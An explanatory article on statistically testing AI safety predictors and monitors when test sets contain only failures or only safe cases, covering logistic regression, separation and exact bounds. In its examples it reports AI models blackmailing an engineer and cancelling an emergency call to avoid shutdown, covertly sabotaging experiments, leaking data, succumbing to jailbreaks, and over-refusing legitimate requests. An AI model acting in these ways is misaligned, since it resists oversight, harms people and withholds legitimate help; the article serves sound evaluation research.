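# Testing a safety predictor when every case failed, or none did

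## Safety predictors and how a test set ends up with one outcome

A safety predictor is a score or yes/no flag meant to indicate, before the outcome is known, whether an AI system will behave unsafely in a particular case. Developers use predictors to decide which requests to block and when to halt an automated task for human review. The outcome is coded 1 if the system behaved unsafely (a failure) and 0 if it did not (a safe case).

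Testing a safety predictor means comparing its scores with what happened afterwards, which requires both failures and safe cases. Many safety test sets contain only one of the two. Such data are called single-class, and the set is either an all-failure set or a no-failure set. If one outcome has only a handful of cases, the data are called near-saturated.

### What predictors look like

Predictors differ mainly in what counts as a case, which can be a single input. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that can call software tools, for instance to filter job applicants. They recorded each model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) at the last token of the prompt, before the answer began, and trained a classifier to predict from them whether the answer would contain a harmful tool call. Such a classifier, called a "probe", takes little compute to run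 because it can reuse the model's internal features instead of passing the whole output through another language model (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026).

Bonás and colleagues then chose the layer at which the probe did best on separate validation data. For one of their models, Qwen3.5-9B, those data held 2,560 responses, two of them failures, both from one family of related scenarios. Failures made up half of the accuracy score and safe cases the other half, so each failure accounted for a quarter of it. They acknowledge in a footnote that this limits the score's reliability.

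A case can also be a whole run of an agent, a language model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) give the example of an agent that reads customer records, saves them to a file and emails a summary outside the company. No single step looks alarming, but together they leak data. Their monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has touched, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. From earlier runs, they estimated how likely an agent in each state is to commit a violation within the next few steps, and the monitor warns when that probability passes a threshold. The guardrail in *DreamGuard* (2026) similarly estimates present and future risk before each action.

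Finally, the case can be a model. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) tests 14 models on 20 harmful prompts and compares each model's compliance rate with a score computed from its internal activations. Models with higher scores tended to comply less (a correlation of −0.546), but three models with high scores complied with more than 90% of the prompts, and the paper concludes that the score alone is not a sufficient predictor.

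The order of events matters in each of these designs. For example, *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) recorded a risk score at the end of a partial answer that was still safe, then generated eight continuations and counted how many turned unsafe. A score computed on the finished text would have detected unsafe content rather than predicted it, and a detector is easier to build.

### Odds, likelihood and logistic regression

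The usual statistical model for linking a predictor to a yes/no outcome is logistic regression. It works with odds. If p is the probability of a failure, the odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4, or four failures for every safe case. The logarithm of the odds can take any value, negative or positive, and is zero when p is one half. Logistic regression assumes that these log-odds follow a straight line:

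log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·x

The predictor is x. The intercept a is the log-odds of failure when x is zero, and the slope b is the change in log-odds for each one-unit increase in x. If b is zero, x provides no information about the outcome.

Maximum likelihood estimation fits the line by choosing the a and b that make the observed outcomes most probable. Each candidate pair gives every case a probability of failure. The pair's likelihood is the product of these probabilities for the cases that failed and one minus the probability for each safe case. If a pair gives two failures probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and one safe case a probability of 0.2, its likelihood is 0.9 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.432.

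Dhodapkar and Pishori tested their monitor on 72 runs. Their published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (38) | 36 | 2 |
| Safe cases (34) | 4 | 30 |

Let x be 1 for a flagged run and 0 for the others. Among unflagged runs, the odds of failure are 2 to 30, so the intercept is log(2/30), about −2.7. Among flagged runs, the odds are 36 to 4, which is 135 times as high, so the slope is log(135), about 4.9. The slope depends on all four cells of the table.

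### Sensitivity, precision and the curves

The same table gives three common measures of a predictor. Sensitivity is the share of failures that the predictor flags (36 of 38, or 94.7%). The false positive rate is the share of safe cases that it flags (4 of 34, or 11.8%). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are failures (36 of 40, or 90%).

Some of this success may come from the type of task alone. In the 357 runs that Dhodapkar and Pishori collected, agents committed a violation in 100 of 100 research and communication runs, 80 of 100 data-handling runs, and 6 of 157 runs in the other two categories. A rule that flagged every run in the first two categories would have had a sensitivity of 96.8% and a false positive rate of 11.7%, without any monitoring of the agent. The monitor's distinct contribution would then be its advance warning, which averaged 3.7 steps.

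Precision differs from the other two measures in that it depends on prevalence, the share of failures among the cases. Suppose the monitor kept its sensitivity and false positive rate but met a hundred times as many safe runs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (38) | 36 | 2 |
| Safe cases (3,400) | 400 | 3,000 |

Precision falls from 90% to 8%, although the monitor is no worse at its job.

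Most predictors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it becomes a flag. Each threshold has its own two-by-two table. A stricter one might have produced the following (invented) counts in the 72 runs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (38) | 28 | 10 |
| Safe cases (34) | 1 | 33 |

Sensitivity is now 74%, the false positive rate is 3% and precision is 97%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at all thresholds. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a random failure gets a higher score than a random safe case, with ties counting half. A score unrelated to the outcome has an AUROC of 0.5. The precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity, also called recall, and average precision summarizes that curve in one number.

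### How a test set loses one of its outcomes

AI researchers also use "saturated" in a related sense. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models score so close together, near the highest level yet reached, that one cannot reliably tell them apart. The paper found this in nearly half of the 60 benchmarks it examined, and more often in older ones. A benchmark that is useless for ranking models can still contain plenty of failures and safe cases, and testing a predictor depends on the number of each.

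If the prompts in a test set are too easy, no case fails. SimpleSafetyTests consists of 100 blunt requests about severe harms such as self-harm and violence. When Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) introduced it, most of the 15 models they tested gave some unsafe answers. By November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both scored 1.00 on it, according to Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). A single outright failure would have lowered the score to 0.99. Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*, a catalogue page with results for 81 models, now lists the test as saturated.

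Failures can remain rare even with harder prompts. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes its single-turn tests as saturated, because the model gave a harmless response to 99.64% of requests that clearly broke the rules. The company then generated 70,000 new requests that disguised the bad intent better, and the figure was still 99.18%. That second set can still be useful for testing a predictor, since 0.82% of 70,000 responses is more than 570 failures.

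OpenAI announced in its *GPT-5 System Card* that it would retire its older test of disallowed content because recent models were close to perfect on it. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card*, the replacement drew on cases that existing models were not yet handling well, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Selecting cases this way raises the share of failures, and a test set limited to prompts that a model has already failed will contain only failures for that model.

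Strong attacks can also leave a test set with only one outcome. In early 2025, Cisco tested DeepSeek R1 with an automated jailbreaking method, which rewrites harmful requests to get past a model's safeguards. The company used 50 random prompts from the HarmBench collection, and all 50 attacks succeeded (Fortune, 2025).

A small change in test conditions can take the same model from failing no cases to failing nearly all of them. *History Anchors* (2026) describes 100 scenarios in which an agent inherits a record of three harmful steps and must choose the next step. Four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, never chose an unsafe action. With one added sentence asking for consistency with the earlier steps, the same models chose unsafe actions in 91% to 98% of the scenarios.

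Training can also leave a test set with only one outcome. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that on a test in which a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown, Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs, while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a rate of zero. A zero rate may not hold far beyond the test. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got close to zero by training on artificial scenarios similar to the test, but misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike those scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says more generally that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

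Sometimes the system's behaviour is mixed but the scoring rule hides it. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested harmful requests translated into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, using 150 combinations of request and model. Keyword matching, which counts a failure whenever a response contains none of a list of refusal phrases, labelled 144 of the 150 as failures. A stricter judge, a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answer was, labelled only 4 as failures. In a review of 50 responses from one of the models, 31 merely translated the request back into English, so keyword matching was wrong about many of them. No rule was the strictest for every attack. For an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction, a trained classifier found 0 failures in 150 and the language-model judge found 56. A predictor tested on that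 attack would therefore have had no failures to predict under the classifier's labels, but a usable mixture under the judge's.

The last cause is chance. If failures occur independently at a rate p, the probability of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates this for common benchmark sizes. With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a set of 520 prompts shows no failures 59.4% of the time, and a set of 2,100 shows none 12.2% of the time. Expensive tests are much smaller. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated AI laboratory 20 times per model to see whether the agent would secretly sabotage an experiment, and ten of the twelve models never did. A model with a 1 in 20 chance of sabotaging each run would show no sabotage in 20 runs 36% of the time. Likewise, a model with a 1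 in 20 chance of behaving safely in each run would fail all 20 runs 36% of the time.

Data with both outcomes can also contain groups that have only one. On the toxicity benchmark in Stanford AIMS's *BOLD*, for example, 10 of 42 models have the same result on every item.

### One hundred failures, and their mirror image

In one example test set, a safety predictor flags 80 of 100 different prompts beforehand, and all 100 produce a failure. In another, the predictor also flags 80 of 100 prompts, but none produces a failure.

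| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All-failure set: failures | 80 | 20 |
| All-failure set: safe cases | 0 | 0 |
| No-failure set: failures | 0 | 0 |
| No-failure set: safe cases | 80 | 20 |

Real results come close to this pair. *From 8B to Frontier* reports results from a fictional scenario in which a model can cancel the emergency call for a trapped executive who had ordered its shutdown. DeepSeek V3.2 cancelled the call in 100 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none of 100. These runs all repeated one scenario, so a predictor that reads only the prompt would have given them all the same score. A set of 100 different prompts is therefore the more favourable case.

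How often a system fails is easily confused with whether a predictor can tell failures from safe cases. Lynch and colleagues had one model with a good number of both outcomes, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which covertly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. This gives a rough failure rate. In 12 of the 20 runs, the model also voiced a suspicion that it was in a test, a possible warning sign. Sabotage occurred in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. On these numbers the suspicion is close to worthless as a predictor, though they rightly call splits this small weak evidence. The ten models with no covert sabotage help estimate failure rates but can't be used to test whether a predictor separates failures from safe cases.

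The same confusion affects how people rank models. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested whether models refuse dangerous biological requests and answer legitimate ones. Kimi K2.6 refused most often, but its Youden's J (sensitivity minus the false positive rate) was near zero, which means it refused legitimate requests about as often as dangerous ones.

Flagging 80 of the 100 cases in the all-failure set gives a sensitivity of 80%, but it doesn't show whether the predictor flags failures more often than safe runs. Dhodapkar and Pishori also tried a simple keyword filter on their 72 runs, and it flagged 44.7% of the failures and 55.9% of the safe runs. On the failures alone, the filter would have looked mediocre, but the safe runs showed that it was more likely to flag a safe run than a failure.

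## Work out what the data can still identify

A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the same kind would determine its value. If a predictor is tested only on cases that failed, more data of the same kind means more failures, which can determine its sensitivity but not its false positive rate.

### What Bayes' rule needs

A developer who sees a case's score wants to know how likely that case is to fail. Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds:

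odds of failure given the score = overall odds of failure × P(score | failure) / P(score | safe)

P(score | failure) is the probability that a failure gets this score, and P(score | safe) is the same probability for a safe case. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 16 multiplies the odds of failure by 16, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

An all-failure set covers only the top of this ratio. It shows how scores are distributed among failures, and therefore the sensitivity at every threshold. Suppose 95 of the 100 failures score above 0.3, 80 above 0.5 and 40 above 0.8. A developer who wants to catch about 95% of failures like these can set the threshold at 0.3, but can't tell whether that threshold would flag 1% of safe cases or nearly all of them.

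A set with no failures gives only the denominator of the ratio, which is enough to calculate the false positive rate at every threshold. The developer can choose a threshold that flags 1% of safe cases, but will not know how many failures it would miss.

Half of the ratio still sets some limits, because no probability can exceed 1. In the all-failure set of the running example, 20% of failures have no flag. The likelihood ratio for an unflagged case is 0.2 divided by the share of safe cases without a flag, so it can't be lower than 0.2. The absence of a flag therefore cuts the odds of failure by a factor of five at most. In the no-failure set, 80% of safe cases have a flag, so a flag can multiply the odds of failure by 1/0.8, or 1.25, at most. (Both limits treat the observed percentages as exact.)

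### Two worlds with the same test results

Suppose the system from the all-failure set goes into use, and 100 of every 10,000 prompts it receives produce a failure. The predictor still flags 80% of failures, but it might flag 80% of safe prompts or 5% of them.

| Per 10,000 prompts | 80% of safe prompts flagged | 5% of safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged (of 100) | 80 | 80 |
| Safe prompts flagged (of 9,900) | 7,920 | 495 |
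| Failure rate among flagged prompts | 1% | 13.9% |
| Failure rate among unflagged prompts | 1% | 0.2% |

In the first world the predictor is useless, since flagged and unflagged prompts fail equally often. In the second, reviewers would find the same 80 failures by reading 575 flagged prompts instead of the 8,000 flagged in the first. The predictor flagged 80 of 100 failures in the test, which fits both worlds equally well. The worlds differ only in how often the predictor flags safe prompts, and the test included none, so adding more failures would not help tell them apart.

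The no-failure set shows that the predictor flags 80% of safe prompts, but not what share of failures it would flag. It might flag 80% of those too, which would make it useless, or all of them, in which case an unflagged prompt would never fail.

The same ambiguity applies to the slope in a logistic regression. With a yes/no flag, the slope is the log-odds of a flag among failures minus the log-odds of a flag among safe cases. If F is the false positive rate, then in the running example:

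slope = log(0.8 / 0.2) − log(F / (1 − F))

The slope is about 4.3 if F is 5%, 0 if F is 80%, and about −1.6 if F is 95%, in which case a flag is a sign of safety. As F rises from 0% to 100%, the slope falls through every value from plus infinity to minus infinity.

### Why the likelihood of the slope is flat

Fitting the regression directly leads to the same result. In the all-failure set, the likelihood is the product of 100 failure probabilities, 80 for flagged prompts and 20 for unflagged ones:

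likelihood = [1 / (1 + e^−(a+b))]⁸⁰ × [1 / (1 + e^−a)]²⁰

Fix the slope b at any value and raise the intercept a. Both probabilities approach 1, and so does the likelihood:

| Slope | Intercept 5 | Intercept 10 | Intercept 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.00003 | 0.929 | 0.9995 |
| 0 | 0.511 | 0.995 | 0.99997 |
| 3 | 0.851 | 0.999 | 0.99999 |

No likelihood can be higher than 1, so every slope fits the data equally well once the intercept is high enough. If no case failed, the same is true once the intercept is low enough. This also holds for a continuous score or several predictors, since a high enough intercept outweighs any fixed slopes over a finite set of cases.

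Within each column of the table, a positive slope has the highest likelihood because it raises the failure probability of the 80 flagged prompts, all of which failed. It would do the same if the flags were random, so the higher likelihood is not evidence that the flags predict failure. The advantage disappears as the intercept rises, but it can return in any method that keeps the intercept low.

Statisticians summarize this kind of calculation with the profile likelihood, which is the highest likelihood possible at each value of one parameter when the others are free to vary. Raue, Kreutz and colleagues (2012), in *Joining Forces of Bayesian and Frequentist Methodology*, use it to find parameters that the data cannot determine. If the profile is flat, the confidence interval is infinite in both directions. *An easy and efficient approach for testing identifiability of parameters* (2017) explains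 that a flat profile means refitting the other parameters can fully compensate for any change in this one. In the all-failure set, the intercept compensates for the slope, so a likelihood ratio test of whether the slope is zero has a test statistic of 0 and a p-value of 1, whether the predictor is perfect or random.

Drug-safety researchers face the no-failure version of this problem when they pool trials of rare side effects. *Exact Inference for Common Odds Ratio in Meta-Analysis with Zero-Total-Event Studies* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) discusses an analysis of 48 trials of the diabetes drug Avandia, 25 of which had no cardiovascular deaths in either the treatment or the control group. One standard method takes the total number of deaths in a trial as given and models how they split between the groups. With no deaths, only one split is possible, and it has a probability of 1 whether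 or not the drug is harmful. Similarly, if all 100 prompts fail and 80 have flags, exactly 80 failures must have flags.

Researchers have long disputed whether such trials contain any information about the drug's effect. Chen and colleagues argue that they do when pooled with other trials, and propose a method for including them. But the method assumes that each group has at least one event across the pooled trials, and a no-failure set on its own has no events.

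Whether more testing would help depends on why every case had the same outcome. *On structural and practical identifiability* (2021) calls a parameter practically non-identifiable if more measurements of the existing kind would make its confidence interval finite. This applies when a tester draws prompts at random and the system behaves safely on one in 1,000, because a larger sample would eventually include safe cases. Chen and colleagues likewise note that a trial without events suggests the sample was too small, provided that the true risks are above zero. But if the tester kept only prompts that had already failed, more prompts chosen the same way would still include no safe cases.

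### How ordinary separation differs

Infinite estimates also occur in data with both outcomes. Suppose that all 80 flagged prompts had failed and all 20 unflagged prompts had been safe:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 80 | 0 |
| Safe cases | 0 | 20 |

The predictor is perfect on these data. Maximum likelihood tries to give flagged prompts a failure probability of 1 and unflagged prompts a probability of 0, which would take an infinite slope. This is called separation. The slope has no finite estimate here either, but its profile likelihood is far from flat:

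| Slope | All-failure set | Separated set |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1 | 10⁻⁶³ |
| 0 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| 5 | 1 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.96 |

The separated set nearly rules out a slope of zero or below. It can't distinguish a large positive slope from an even larger one, so the confidence interval has a lower bound but no upper bound.

Albert and Anderson (1984), in *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models*, worked out when finite estimates exist. Their conditions, as Ghosh, Li and Mitra (2015) restate them in *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression*, treat the intercept as one more column of data, with the value 1 for every case. Give each column a weight, and add up the weighted values for each case. There are three possibilities:

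- Complete separation: some choice of weights makes the sum positive for every failure and negative for every safe case.
- Quasi-complete separation: the best one can do is a sum of zero or more for every failure and zero or less for every safe case, with some cases at exactly zero. The weights can't all be zero.
- Overlap: no weights achieve either.

Finite maximum likelihood estimates exist only if the data overlap, as *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) states.

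When every case failed, a weight of 1 on the intercept and 0 on the flag gives every case a sum of 1. Complete separation requires positive sums for failures and negative sums for safe cases, and there are no safe cases here. The intercept therefore separates the data completely without the predictor. When no case failed, a weight of −1 on the intercept and 0 on the flag does the same.

The weights also show why we can identify the sign of the slope under ordinary separation. If u is the weight on the intercept and v is the weight on the flag, an unflagged case has a sum of u and a flagged case has a sum of u + v. In the separated set, u must be negative and u + v positive, so v must be positive. In the all-failure set, both sums must be positive, so v can be positive, zero or negative, as in the weights (1, 3), (1, 0) and (1, −0.5).

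Quasi-complete separation is common with yes/no flags because one empty cell in the two-by-two table is enough to cause it. If 5 of the 20 unflagged prompts had failed, the slope estimate would still be infinite, since no flagged prompt was safe. The intercept estimate would be finite, at log(5/15), or about −1.1.

By these definitions, single-class data are a case of complete separation, but *Logistic regression in three-point designs* (Vågerö and Sundberg, 2004) lists "only one response type" as a separate category. This distinction is more useful for testing a predictor, because the word "separation" might suggest that the predictor did well.

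Separation can also happen by chance. In *Randomization-Based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2025), Pin, Bretz and colleagues simulated a drug trial in which the dose had no effect on the outcome. Complete separation occurred in 18% of simulated trials with 49 patients, 3.4% of those with 98 and none of those with 490. So in a very small test set, the sign of an infinite slope is weak evidence of the true direction.

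A separate problem arises if the predictor flags every case. The model then depends only on the sum a + b, so no mixture of outcomes can distinguish the intercept from the slope. Geyer (2023), in *Stat 5421 Lecture Notes*, distinguishes this redundancy, which one fixes by dropping a parameter, from estimates that go to infinity. Estimating a and b separately requires some unflagged cases.

### What fitting software prints

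Some programs can't fit single-class data. Stata stops with the message "outcome does not vary", and some classifiers in the Python library scikit-learn give an error if the data contain only one class. The Stata message can also appear when the data contain both outcomes. According to Lin, in *Interpreting "outcome does not vary" error message when running logistic*, the usual cause is an outcome coded 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1. In *A stata question* (2007), a user got the error with 875 cases of one outcome and 2,185 of the other. Someone replied that the coding might be wrong, or that missing predictor values might have removed every case of one outcome. Missing values could have the same effect in a safety test if, for example, the software records a risk score only when the model answers, and every safe case is a refusal. It is therefore worth counting the outcomes among the cases the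 program used.

Other programs return numbers. The glm function in R starts by giving each failed case a fitted failure probability of 0.75. On the all-failure set, each step then raises the intercept by slightly more than 1 and leaves the slope at essentially zero. After 25 steps, the default limit, the intercept is about 26.6, with a standard error of about 80,000. The slope's standard error is about 89,000. The fitted probabilities are within three parts in a trillion of 1, which is not close enough to trigger R's warning that "fitted probabilities numerically 0 or 1 occurred". The slope of zero only reflects where the algorithm started, so it isn't evidence that the predictor is useless.

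Programs differ more in how they handle ordinary separation. UCLA's *What is complete or quasi complete separation in logistic regression* runs four programs on the same eight cases, in which one of the two predictors perfectly separates the outcomes. SAS warns that the maximum likelihood estimate does not exist, then prints a slope of 4.5 for that predictor with a standard error of 12.7. R prints a slope of 15.3 with a standard error of 27,363, along with its warning about fitted probabilities. SPSS detects a perfect fit and gives no estimates, and Stata stops because the predictor "predicts data perfectly". The likelihood reaches its maximum only at an infinite slope, so the two printed slopes are just the values SAS and R had reached when they stopped iterating.

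Large standard errors can make a strong result look insignificant. Geyer fits a model to eight cases in which the outcome is 0 whenever x is 40 or less and 1 whenever x is 60 or more. R reports a slope of 2.4, with a standard error of 5,806 and a p-value of 1. But a likelihood ratio test on the same data gives a p-value of 0.0009, and Geyer's 95% confidence region contains only slopes above 0.03. When every case has the same outcome, a likelihood ratio test shows no effect, so running one helps to distinguish such data from data like Geyer's.

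None of these symptoms proves separation. *computational problems with glm etc* (2012) fits an intercept-only model in R to ten cases with outcome 1 and five with outcome 0. The correct estimate is 0.69, with a standard error of 0.55. From a poor starting value, R returned 71.97, with a standard error of 17 million and the usual warning.

A reasonable-looking estimate also doesn't prove that the data determined it. SAS's slope of 4.5, with a standard error of 12.7, could pass for an ordinary imprecise result if a reader overlooked the warnings. Adding Firth's penalty to the log-likelihood gives a finite slope even when every case has the same outcome. Ogawa and Tomo (2023), in *Existence of Firth's modified estimates in binomial regression models*, proved that such an estimate exists whenever no column of the predictor data is redundant, whatever the outcomes are.

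### What the data show about failure risk

The all-failure set doesn't identify the slope, but it does show that the risk of failure was high for both flagged and unflagged prompts. As the intercept rises without limit, the fitted probabilities converge to 1. Geyer recommends concentrating on these probabilities rather than on the coefficients, and recalls Larry Brown's remark that nobody would ever understand the intervals for the coefficients. *Robust model-based estimation for binary outcomes in genomics studies* (Park, Lipka and Eck, 2021) also uses one-sided intervals for the probabilities when data are separated. For a case that failed, the interval ends at 1, so only the lower limit has to be calculated.

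When both groups have a high risk of failure, the slope can still be large in either direction. Suppose flagged prompts fail with probability 0.99999 and unflagged prompts with probability 0.999. The odds of failure are then about 100 times as high for flagged prompts, and the probability that all 100 prompts fail is 0.98. If the two failure probabilities are swapped, the odds are about 100 times as high for unflagged prompts, and the probability that all 100 fail is still 0.92. In both cases, the flag makes little practical difference under the test conditions because almost every prompt fails.

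This conclusion covers only the range of scores in the test. Vågerö and Sundberg describe the equivalent problem in a drug trial where every patient responds, or none does. The researchers learn only that they chose doses outside the range where the response changes, and that they need to add doses in the direction of that range. If every prompt in the all-failure set scored above 0.2, the test provides no evidence about whether risk falls sharply below 0.2.

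The conclusion also requires that the tester did not select the prompts for having failed. If the tester kept 100 failures from a pool of 10,000 prompts, the other 9,900 may include many safe prompts with the same scores.

Where neither problem applies, the 20 unflagged failures are informative. A developer who blocked only flagged prompts would have let all 20 through, and each would have led to unsafe behaviour. In the no-failure set, the same policy would have blocked 80 harmless prompts.

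## Bound the failure rate and the predictor's visible error rate

Single-class data cannot determine the slope, but they do limit other quantities. From 100 failures in 100 prompts, one can calculate how low the failure rate could plausibly be, how far the predictor's sensitivity could be from the observed 80%, and how much the failure rates of flagged and unflagged prompts could differ. These calculations assume that the prompts are independent random draws, which they often are not.

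### The exact bound and the rule of three

Setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability of no failures in n cases, to 5% and solving for the failure rate p gives an upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of the 100 cases failed, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95%. Any higher rate would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. The probability that all n cases fail is pⁿ, where p is the failure rate, so if all 100 failed, the one-sided 95% lower bound is 0.05^(1/100), or 97.0%. A two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% for each end, which reduces this lower bound to 96.4%.

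The upper bound is about 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and log(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for samples above 30, as a reminder to surgeons who were reporting no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. The exact formula is better for smaller samples. The ten models that never covertly sabotaged the experiment of Lynch and colleagues had 20 runs each, so the exact upper bound on each model's sabotage rate is 13.9%, against 15% from the shortcut. Cisco's 50 successful attacks out of 50 on DeepSeek R1 imply a success rate of at least 94.2% on prompts of that kind.

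The bound describes a bad case, and Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, warn that combining several such bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. They propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate after n clean cases, which is 0.4% for 100 cases. They apply it to a hospital that had two complications in 500 feeding-tube insertions, changed its procedure, and then had none in 125. The formula gives 0.32%, below the old rate of 0.4%, and they take this as a sign that the risk fell. But even at the old rate, there would be a 61% chance of no complications in 125 insertions. The formula gives a figure below 0.4% after any clean run longer than 100, so the comparison is very weak evidence of improvement.

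### Why the usual interval collapses

The textbook confidence interval for a proportion relies on the normal approximation. It takes the observed share s and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where

standard error = √(s(1 − s)/n)

If s is 0 or 1, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width. When s is close to either value, the interval can extend below 0% or above 100%. With 99 failures in 100 prompts, for example, the formula gives an interval from 97.0% to 101.0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows both problems on a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions.

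Bowyer and colleagues also simulated 80,000 test sets with known success rates. At 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over success rates from 0 to 1, and the intervals contain the true rate far less often when it is near 0 or 1. If 99% of prompts truly produce a failure, 100 prompts will all fail 37% of the time, and each time the interval runs from 100% to 100% and misses the true rate. Bootstrapping, which resamples the observed cases, gives the same interval, because every resample of 100 failures contains 100 failures.

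Several other methods work. For 100 failures in 100 prompts, they give these two-sided 95% intervals:

| Method | Interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson score | 96.3% to 100% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 96.4% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 96.4% to 99.98% |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson and Bayesian intervals because exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary. When every case has the same outcome, the choice among the three hardly matters.

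### The predictor's sensitivity and the gap in failure rates

Sensitivity in the all-failure set is an ordinary proportion, since the predictor flagged some failures and missed others. If it flagged 80 of 100 failures, the exact 95% interval for sensitivity is 71% to 87%, and the interval for the share it misses is 13% to 29%. If it flagged 80 of 100 cases in the no-failure set, the interval for its false positive rate is also 71% to 87%.

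The failure rates of flagged and unflagged prompts need separate bounds. All 80 flagged prompts failed, and so did all 20 unflagged ones. To be 95% confident in both bounds at once, one can calculate each at 97.5%:

| | Failures | Lower bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 of 80 | 0.025^(1/80) = 95.5% |
| Unflagged | 20 of 20 | 0.025^(1/20) = 83.2% |

The difference in failure rates (flagged minus unflagged) is lowest, at −4.5 percentage points, if flagged prompts fail 95.5% of the time and unflagged prompts always fail. It is highest, at +16.8 points, if flagged prompts always fail and unflagged prompts fail 83.2% of the time. The range is wide mostly because there are few unflagged prompts. Reducing the upper limit to 5 points would take 72 unflagged prompts, all failing, or about 360 prompts in total if the predictor kept flagging 80%.

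The odds ratio, whose logarithm is the slope, still has no limits. Medical researchers who pool trials therefore exclude those with no events in either arm when they measure the odds ratio or the relative risk, but include them when they measure the risk difference, as Friedrich, Adhikari and Beyene describe. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, advises that such trials provide no information about either ratio. In an all-failure set, however, the ratio of the two failure rates does have limits, 0.955 and 1.20, because neither rate can be far below 100%.

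Bayesian methods will give an interval for the odds ratio anyway. Bowyer and colleagues recommend giving each group's rate a uniform prior and computing the odds ratio from the two posteriors. On the all-failure set, this gives a median odds ratio of about 3.9 in favour of the predictor, because 80 failures out of 80 push the estimated rate closer to 100% than 20 out of 20 do. If the predictor had flagged 20 prompts at random and all 100 had failed, the same method would have made a flag look like a sign of safety.

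A bound on the difference in failure rates between flagged and unflagged prompts is more useful in the all-failure set than in the no-failure set. When nearly everything fails, a gap of at most 16.8 points means that unflagged prompts are still likely to fail. In the no-failure set, the difference lies between −16.8 and +4.5 points, but even a small gap can matter when failures are rare. For example, the predictor would be very useful if flagged prompts failed 4% of the time and unflagged prompts 0.01% of the time, which these bounds allow.

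### How much a clean result proves

Kaur applies the exact bound to public safety benchmarks. If a model produces no harmful outputs in 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench collection, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. If it produces none in 2,100 prompts, the bound is 0.14%, or one in 701.

Kaur then asks how far a clean result should shift belief between two possible harm rates, one of them half the other. The shift depends on the likelihood ratio, here between the higher rate and the lower one. For 520 clean prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is (0.99/0.995)⁵²⁰, or 0.073, so the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of about 14. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the odds barely move. Kaur calculates how many clean prompts it takes to reach various standards:

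| Standard | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of this rate, compared with half of it | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Less than a 5% chance of a clean result at this rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The standard should depend on how bad each kind of error is. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start even, Kaur's rule requires cutting them a hundredfold. AdvBench is too small for that even at a harm rate of 1%. The table also applies when every case fails, with safe behaviour as the rare event. If 1% of cases were safe, the chance of 299 cases all failing would be less than 5%.

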